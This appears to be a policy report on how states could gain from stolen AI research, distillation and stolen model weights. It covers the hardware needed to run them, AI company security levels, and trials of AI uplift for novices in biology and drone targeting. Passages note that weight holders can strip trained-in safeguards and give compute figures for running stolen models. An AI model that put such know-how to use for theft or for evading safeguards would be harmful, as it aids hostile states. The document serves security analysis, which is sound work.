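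OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, to work through problems step by step. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the good ones. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety group Redwood Research, says that OpenAI kept the work secret for about ten months before releasing o1 in September 2024. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months of the release, some with several times less computing power. A capable lab that had learned the secret at the start might have begun up to ten months sooner, partly because it would have known that the approach worked, just as Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked.

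Stolen methods can also be valued by the computing power they save. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, methods two years ahead of the thief's own are equivalent to eight times the computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. At the 2012–2023 rate, stolen methods would have to be about 27 months ahead to match a cluster 10 times larger, and almost four and a half years ahead to match one 100 times larger.

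Shlegeris doubts that insiders know nearly that much, guessing in the Redwood post that working inside a leading AI company is about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future. On the same trend, that would be worth about a quarter more computing power. The guess covers only information that helps make AI safe, so it is a loose guide to what a rival would gain. Shlegeris also argues that the companies have little "secret sauce," because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. Shlegeris acknowledges in a footnote that distillation may make those models look closer to the leading ones than their developers' methods are.

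The trend is an average, so a single breakthrough could be worth much more. But Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The examples of fast copying all involve strong teams, so they are not evidence that a short idea would do much for engineers who have never completed a large training run.

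A stolen training method may leave no visible trace in a model, so outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether it helped. Copied hardware can be easier to identify, as when Soviet engineers left an Intel part number on their copied chip. The AI company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and a court dismissed the case. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received or used the stolen material. If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that a particular file or method influenced one of OpenAI's models.

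### How a model learns from another model's answers

A developer distills a strong model by sending it many questions, saving the answers and training its own model to predict them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models, because their terms of service forbid it. Distillation is a borderline case of stolen research because it requires no break-in and the developer is copying something it could buy.

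*The Distillation Game* tested how much a weak model can learn this way. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports the scores of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Training material | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

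The worked solutions helped a great deal with the easy problems, but with the harder ones they helped hardly more than plain answers did. Meta's own tuned version of the same model solves about three-quarters of the grade-school problems, so the large gain on easy problems may have come mostly from teaching the model to use abilities it already had.

A stronger student model can gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems before it was trained on a larger Qwen model's outputs and 67.8% afterwards. When the researchers removed the reasoning from those outputs and trained the student on the answers alone, its score fell to 31.4%. The two models had similar original training, so the larger one's outputs may have added little.

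The size of the student model also matters. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%, and guessing would give about 25%. A developer that wants most of a frontier model's abilities therefore needs a large model of its own to train.

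Distillation is also only an early step. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that developers mainly use copied answers to start a model off in a new field, such as advanced physics. They need roughly a million well-chosen questions, and finding good ones is often the hardest part. They then have to filter the answers, generate more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best one to copy, and researchers have repeatedly found that adding another model's answers made the model they were training worse. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls using copied answers "fundamentally a research problem".

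A lab can't copy the reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that this matters for long tasks because a model that only imitates good solutions rarely sees what to do after a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning exposes it to its own mistakes and teaches it to recover. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, the model succeeds 37% of the time. If it can recover from nine mistakes in ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The two models could get almost the same score on a test of short questions.

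### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies reached American models through resellers that hid where requests came from, and through premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. It says the companies had taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness."

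The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had made development significantly faster and cheaper, but they didn't say by how much. They called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The advisory says that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The American models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release that January. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions, but in that case the mid-2025 end date is wrong.

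A similar dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July 2026. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train it. When a White House official made much the same accusation in July, Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, implying that this was too little time to train a frontier model, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. The timing doesn't rule out a contribution from older Claude models, which the advisory also lists.

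Xia's reply is unusually specific. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance and called the accusations smears. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) observed that the ministry had not answered the specific allegations and that, as far as anyone knew, neither had the companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. In July the same ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models at all, while also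 calling the practice widespread, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

### How much the Chinese companies gained

The most useful numbers come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three of the companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share too small to matter. He estimates that the other two collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3, which he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data.

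Epoch AI's independent estimate is that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be far larger on a single mathematics test, but they shrink when a model has to do well at many things. Epoch AI describes its evidence as patchy. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threefold saving would offset roughly eight months of that growth.

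That is probably the most time the companies gained, because it assumes that distillation helps with the whole of training. Lambert thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance. According to an article on the website Interconnected, losing access to American models would set some Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would hurt small independent ones most. But the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Just Security, considers distillation part of the reason for China's rapid progress. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found Chinese papers, many by researchers linked to the military, that describe efforts to copy American models' reasoning. The papers are good evidence of intent, but they don't measure how much the copying helped.

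According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without distillation. In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. A lab whose distilled model surpasses the original in some field must be contributing a good deal of its own research.

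Companies can also make distilling their models less useful. The agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, much as American officials once passed flawed chip designs to the Soviet Union. Strong labs can test for altered answers, as the advisory says the Chinese companies already do, but a weaker lab would be more likely to train on them.

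### Russian, Iranian and North Korean developers

The advisory names no company from Russia, Iran or North Korea. The nearest thing to an accusation is a memo OpenAI sent to Congress in February 2026, which described distillation as largely tied to China "and occasionally Russia," according to the Taipei Times (2026). The newspaper does not identify a Russian developer or a model that benefited.

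Google's threat researchers saw groups linked to all three governments using AI models as tools. According to TechInformed, an Iranian group used AI to research its targets and invent plausible reasons for contacting them, and a North Korean group used it to profile potential targets. But Google (2026) had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups. It blamed the frequent attempts to copy its models on private companies around the world.

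The lack of public reports of such campaigns is better evidence against large ones than small ones. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, so it would probably have noticed millions from Iran. But it identified Moonshot partly by matching account data to the public profiles of senior staff, and staff at a North Korean weapons laboratory have no such profiles. A company may also block suspicious accounts without announcing it, and has more reason to publicize copying by a commercial rival than by a laboratory that sells no products.

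A developer can also avoid detection by distilling an open-weight model on its own computers. The Russian companies Yandex and T-Bank have built models on top of Alibaba's Qwen, which is free to download. Russian developers who can start from a good Chinese model have less reason to copy an American one secretly.

A university in any of the three countries could carry out distillation on a small scale, despite the lack of cases. Each *DistillGuard* experiment took about 15 hours on a single graphics chip. But Iran and North Korea probably lack the computing power and experience to turn copied answers into a model near the frontier. They could still make a small model that is good at one task, though for most purposes it would be worse than the best open-weight models they can already download.

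## What a state needs to run stolen model weights

A state that steals weights doesn't have to train a model, because the weights are the product of training. Training is far more expensive than running the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million and that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At those prices, the money spent on training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers.

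To run a model, a computer splits a question into tokens, turns each token into a series of numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights in successive layers of calculations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nobody has to know why a particular weight has its value, and even the model's developers mostly don't know.

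An engineer can also ask a stolen copy some questions and find out within minutes whether it works. Soviet physicists could not be sure of the American bomb design until they had made enough plutonium to test it. Cohen and Levinthal describe an extreme case in which anyone can use information without special expertise. Weights come much closer to that case than a missile drawing does, because the file already contains the product of the developer's skill, much as a PCR machine now does work that once took a skilled technician.

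According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how many layers there are and how they connect. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, since the shape of each block of numbers reveals a lot about its layer. The weights reveal less about some details, such as how the model keeps track of word order. But the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights. Training methods are much more scattered, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief would have to collect them from code, documents, conversations and people.

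The state also needs serving code, the software that loads the weights onto the chips and handles requests. Free programs such as vLLM already do this for many open-weight models, so a few competent engineers could adapt one to the stolen model. They would have more work if the owner had designed the model to run on its own chips, as Google does. Electricity is a smaller problem. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, which a diesel generator can supply.

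### What one server can do

The chips need enough memory to hold all the weights at once. A trillion weights stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of this size, takes up about 520 gigabytes at 4 bits, and Local AI Master, a technical blog, lists eight H100s as suitable hardware for it.

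Developers often store weights at 16 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits usually makes a model only slightly worse, and it greatly reduces the number of chips:

| Model | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Minimum number of 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| One trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| One trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 7 |
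| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums for the weights alone. Kimi K3's published file is somewhat larger because some of its weights use more than 4 bits. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run the model. This is probably because the chips have to exchange a lot of data for every token.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how many chips it would take to run a stolen one. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), and newer models may be larger or smaller.

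A server that can hold a model may still serve only a few dozen people at once. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured how fast Nvidia's H200 chips run Kimi models with a trillion parameters. When each user received 30 tokens a second, a chip processed 974 tokens a second, so an eight-chip server would process about 7,800. That total includes text the model reads as well as text it writes. Each request in the test had 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, so only about a ninth of the total, roughly 870 tokens a second, would be new text. That is enough for about 29 users at 30 tokens a second each. If users accept 23 tokens a second, the server can handle about 42.

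The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with 80-gigabyte chips would probably do worse. Every open conversation needs its own working memory, and loading a 500-gigabyte model leaves the smaller server only 140 gigabytes for all of them.

Agents use more tokens than people do. In a May 2026 benchmark from NVIDIA, a server with eight H200s ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 128 simultaneous requests at about 8 tokens a second each. At that speed, an agent would take about 34 hours to write a million tokens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. The server would need more than three hours to process that many, so it could finish about seven full-length attempts a day.

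Newer hardware is much faster. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, Nvidia's GB300 system processes 5,601 tokens a second per chip while giving each user 50 tokens a second. Even so, a single server can support only a small design team, and a whole ministry or a large number of AI agents would need far more. A state can start using stolen weights with very little computing power, but the amount it has limits how widely it can use them.

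### How fast outsiders ran leaked models

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Meta had trained the largest model on about 2,000 chips for three weeks. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. On March 10, a week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published a free program that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Within days, hobbyists had it running, though extremely slowly, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

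Outsiders adapted the models quickly too. Ten days after the leak, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions. LLaMA only continued whatever text a user typed, so this training made it much more useful.

A spy agency would find a stolen frontier model harder to run than LLaMA. Meta had published LLaMA's architecture and the code to run it, and had deliberately kept the models small. Thousands of volunteers then shared their improvements in public, whereas a state would have to limit the work to a few trusted people.

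RAND counts this as one known leak of a model among the most capable of its time, and says there was arguably a second. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral. It had the same design as a model that existing programs could load, so people were running it before they knew for certain who had made it. A closed model with an unusual design might delay engineers for weeks, but neither leak suggests that getting it to run would take years, as centrifuges and jet engines did.

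### Open-weight models in Russia, Iran and North Korea

The three states' use of open-weight models is evidence of what they could do with stolen weights, because anyone who downloads such a model gets the same kind of file that a thief would. This comparison somewhat overstates the usefulness of stolen weights, since published models come with instructions and free software.

Russian companies use foreign weights on a large scale. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed only 54% of the tokens on its cloud platform, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek's models 13.5%, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5%. On a rival platform owned by the telecoms company MTS, use of Chinese models in those six months was 11 times as high as in all of 2025. Customers chose the Chinese models for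 their low prices and easier payment under sanctions, as well as for their quality.

Russian firms also modify foreign models. T-Bank spent about 120 million rubles (roughly $1.5 million) on T-Pro 2.0, which is based on Qwen, according to www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025). AI Alliance Russia, an industry group, promotes ready-made open models as a way to avoid training comparable ones from scratch.

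The state-controlled bank Sber says it trained its newest GigaChat models from scratch, according to Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025). Clark (2025) observed in *Import AI 417* that earlier open GigaChat models scored significantly worse than Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, both free to download. Sber gained experience and independence by training its own models, which the scores don't measure, but a Russian company that only wanted a good model would have done better to download one.

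Iranian developers have done similar work on a smaller scale. In 2024 researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind, a Persian-language model, on top of Meta's Llama 2, and the Iranian company Part released Dorna, based on Llama 3. Both are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This work shows that Iranian engineers can run and adapt foreign weights, but not that they could operate a frontier model for many users.

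The evidence on North Korea comes from hackers' mistakes. In August 2026, the South Korean security firm Genians reported what it found on a server used by Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korea's main intelligence agency. The hackers had installed three free programs for running open models on their own machines. They had also set up a feature that lets a model search a collection of documents before it answers, which would help them sort through stolen files.

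The hackers had saved Korean-language blog posts for beginners, including one on extracting text from audio recordings. Genians found no sign that they had trained or fine-tuned a model of their own, and concluded that the group was still learning to build public models into its operations. Nobody has confirmed these findings independently, according to The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools*, but they are consistent with a longer-standing practice. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes North Korean operators reusing open-source software with minimal changes.

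People who needed a beginner's guide could therefore run a model, which is a much lower requirement than any in the histories of vaccines or missiles. But the programs they chose usually run small models on ordinary computers. A hacking group's server is also weak evidence of what North Korea's best computer scientists can do.

### How much computing power they have

Public figures on AI chips in the three countries are scarce, and some are several years old. Russia has by far the most chips. In 2021, three Yandex supercomputers had nearly 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year. Each server could hold eight advanced AI chips, so the shipments may have included almost 8,900 chips.

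A shipment of that size would be enough to run a trillion-parameter model for tens of thousands of people at once, and Russia could reserve part of it for weapons designers and intelligence officers. The leading American companies have far more chips, and a single data centre can contain hundreds of thousands. IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* describes Russian developers concentrating on more efficient algorithms to make up for limited computing power. Russia is therefore much better equipped to run a stolen frontier model than to train one.

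Iran's supply is harder to estimate, because American export controls forbid selling it advanced chips and any imports have to come through intermediaries. Simorgh, a supercomputer that Iran unveiled in 2021, ran at about 0.56 petaflops. Yandex's fastest machine reached 21.5 petaflops that year, about 38 times as much. Both figures are for scientific calculations rather than AI, and Iranian firms may have smuggled in many better chips since. A single server would be enough to start using stolen weights, and Iran has obtained more closely guarded equipment for its nuclear program.

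North Korea seems to have the least suitable hardware. The Human Rights Foundation's newsletter (HRF) refers to the country's apparent inability to get advanced AI chips. A South Korean state think tank found that North Korean researchers had used a consumer graphics card, according to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*. The article calls the card an RTX 2700, but Nvidia sold no card by that name, so it was probably the RTX 2070, a 2018 card with 8 gigabytes of memory. It would take at least 63 of these cards to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, and the slow connections between them would make the model almost unusable.

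North Korea's supply of chips may be improving. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that the country has been bringing in graphics chips for hacking and AI development, though the site relies on anonymous sources. North Korea could also rent servers abroad under a false name, as its IT workers already use false names to get jobs, but the servers' owner might notice the stolen weights.

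A state with only a few graphics cards can run a smaller model instead. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer card trail the best models by a year or less. For such a state, a free small model may be more useful than a stolen large one it cannot run.

### How well the companies protect their weights

RAND's report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. It also defines five security levels, each of which should protect weights against a stronger kind of attacker:

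| Level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by states with strong hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that neither fully reached level 3. If so, the companies could probably stop most criminals, but not a determined effort by Russia, and perhaps not one by Iran or North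 Korea. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the reviews and said that RAND had done them without access to the company's internal systems. An outside review could miss defences a company keeps secret. But Anthropic had admitted much the same weakness in a risk report in August. It said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

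Better protection could slow the companies' research. Rosen said that they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and give fewer employees access, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes stored on researchers' own laptops. The companies have begun hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

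North Korea already has a way to get people inside AI companies. 38 North reports that some North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, look for positions at these companies, and that a few have permission to steal their employers' technology. On the day that one of them interviewed with an AI organization, about 20 other companies offering AI jobs also showed interest in the worker. However, a remote programming job at a small AI firm would still leave a worker far from having access to a leading company's weights.

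No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of. A state that only runs a stolen model on its own servers also leaves much less evidence than one that builds a missile from stolen designs. But the weight files are very large, so a company has a chance to notice someone copying them.

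### What stolen weights would add

A state that steals model weights mostly avoids the difficulty of turning a stolen file into something that works. Its gains are still limited, first because a free alternative is never far behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

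Other estimates are larger. In July AISI put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may better reflect the gap in real work, since developers can tune their models to public tests.

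Suppose a state steals a model that is six months ahead of the best open models and takes two months to get it running. It then has four months before it could download something equally good for free. To keep its advantage it would have to steal again, and every attempt risks exposing its hackers or informants. Soviet officials credited the F-18 papers with saving about five years on radar. A stolen model can cover far more subjects than those papers, but its advantage is much shorter-lived.

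A state that steals a model can use it without supervision, but that is not much of an advantage over using an open model, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained-in safeguards.

An average gap can also hide an important difference. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated network attacks, and it succeeded once. The two best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. At these rates, a state would need an average of ten attempts per success with Kimi K3, and fewer than two with either closed model. Ten full-length attempts would take about a day and a half at the speed of the DeepSeek server.

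For a state with few chips, this is a good reason to want the stolen model, but only if running it doesn't take much more computing power. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the average cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for Z.AI's open GLM-5.2, using the developers' advertised prices. Those prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing each model used.

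The gap would matter most if a closed model could do something that no open model could. In December 2026, Faisal reports, the NSA warned that recent, undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a serious threat to current encryption. It also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Being able to break current encryption for even a few months could be extremely valuable to a spy agency. But a thief might not need the weights, because a written description of the discovery could be enough.

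Companies could also stop releasing free models. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, and if Chinese developers kept their strongest models private, the gap between stolen and free models would grow. Russia, Iran and North Korea would have much more reason to steal, from Chinese companies as well as American ones.

Improving a model takes more skill than running it. Stanford's $600 project and the Persian models show that a small team can adapt one to a language or task. Building its successor requires new data, training methods, many more chips and engineers who have managed large training runs, none of which come with the weights. A state could distill the stolen model into a smaller one without any company watching its queries, but the result would not surpass the original. A state that stopped training its own models because it had a stolen one could also lose the skill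 to train them. East German firms seem to have cut back their own research in a similar way when the Stasi supplied them with stolen research.

A state also needs people who can act on a model's answers. The Stasi's documents were of little use until an engineer found the few that mattered, and a model that can read and summarize a stolen archive might do much of that searching. People can also ask it follow-up questions, which they can't do with a stolen drawing. But even with a model's help, North Korea's vaccine developers would still have needed a factory. And if a model suggests three reasons why a vaccine batch has failed, someone still has to take the samples, run the tests and recognize which reason is right.

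## Whether AI models can make up for missing experts

If stolen research is of little use without experts to interpret it, a state that lacks them might use an AI model instead. It could steal the model, but it could also download a free one, since free models are less than a year behind the best models and some run on a single server.

In Dreyfus's formula, γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), an AI model that explained unfamiliar material would lower d, the difficulty of the knowledge, much as the PCR machine did. If the model halved d, a weak program that could use 5 of every 100 stolen units would be able to use almost 10, and a strong program that could use 60 would be able to use 84. The weak program would nearly double the number of units it could use, but the strong program would gain about five times as many additional units.

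The two numbers are only an illustration. No published trial has given people stolen research and a model to interpret it. The nearest evidence comes from trials in which people attempted technical work they had not trained for, some with a model and some without.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with tasks based on how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on these tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without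 the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants received training only in safety and in how to use a model.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have substantially lowered or raised the chance of success.

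The clearest benefit was in growing human cells. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session, with success rates of 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks in more than one way, so a single result of that strength is only moderately convincing.

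Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the model group than in the comparison group.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one.

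More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells with no teacher, although the researchers had expected this to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. These results fit Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge slows people down more often than it stops them.

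### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the small effect was only partly due to participants lacking the manual skill to follow good advice from the models. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task in which people had to choose materials and a method at the computer before doing anything by hand.

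By the new count, only 29 people in the model group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded. The original study had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, so its success rate was only 21%, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials and often used them.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose workable plans may also have been more skilled at the hands-on work. More than half of them still failed, so better advice would not have been enough for everyone.

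Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find a larger benefit. But the newest models still have trouble with laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test the company introduced in November 2026, which consists of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better on the test than an earlier model but still had weaknesses.

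### Written tests give a rosier picture

By early 2025, the AI model o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates such models. Beginners with access to such models did much better on written tasks than in the laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

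On three of the four question sets with expert scores, beginners using AI models beat experts working without them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the beginners look better by comparison. The beginners also didn't make full use of the models. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49%, experts scored 33%, and beginners with models scored 25%. A state that lacks experts may also lack people who can tell when to trust a model.

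One task put participants in a position like that of a thief who already has the right file, by giving them the published paper on which the task was based. The models made no real difference here, as people scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already supplied most of what a model could have offered. If so, models and stolen documents may partly replace each other rather than make each other more valuable. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

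*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 management consultants. Those who could use ChatGPT did better than a control group on three data-science tasks, though not as well as expert data scientists. When they later had to work without ChatGPT, they showed no sign of having learned anything lasting. A state that relied on a foreign company's model could therefore lose the benefit as soon as the company blocked its accounts. Keeping a copy of the model's weights removes that risk, but the state's engineers may still learn little.

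Weapons engineering has no comparable public trial, but Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives results for models working alone. The models wrote guidance software for a simulated drone and could revise it after each test flight. Claude Opus 5 hit the target in 20% of 540 launches, and the open-weight Kimi K3 in 1.6%. Against a parked, brightly coloured car the rates were 80% and 15%, while nearly every attempt failed against camouflaged or evasive vehicles. The gap between the two models is much wider here than on general tests, which would give a weapons program more reason to steal a closed model. Anthropic acknowledges that simulations cannot replace tests with real hardware.

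### How hackers use models on stolen files

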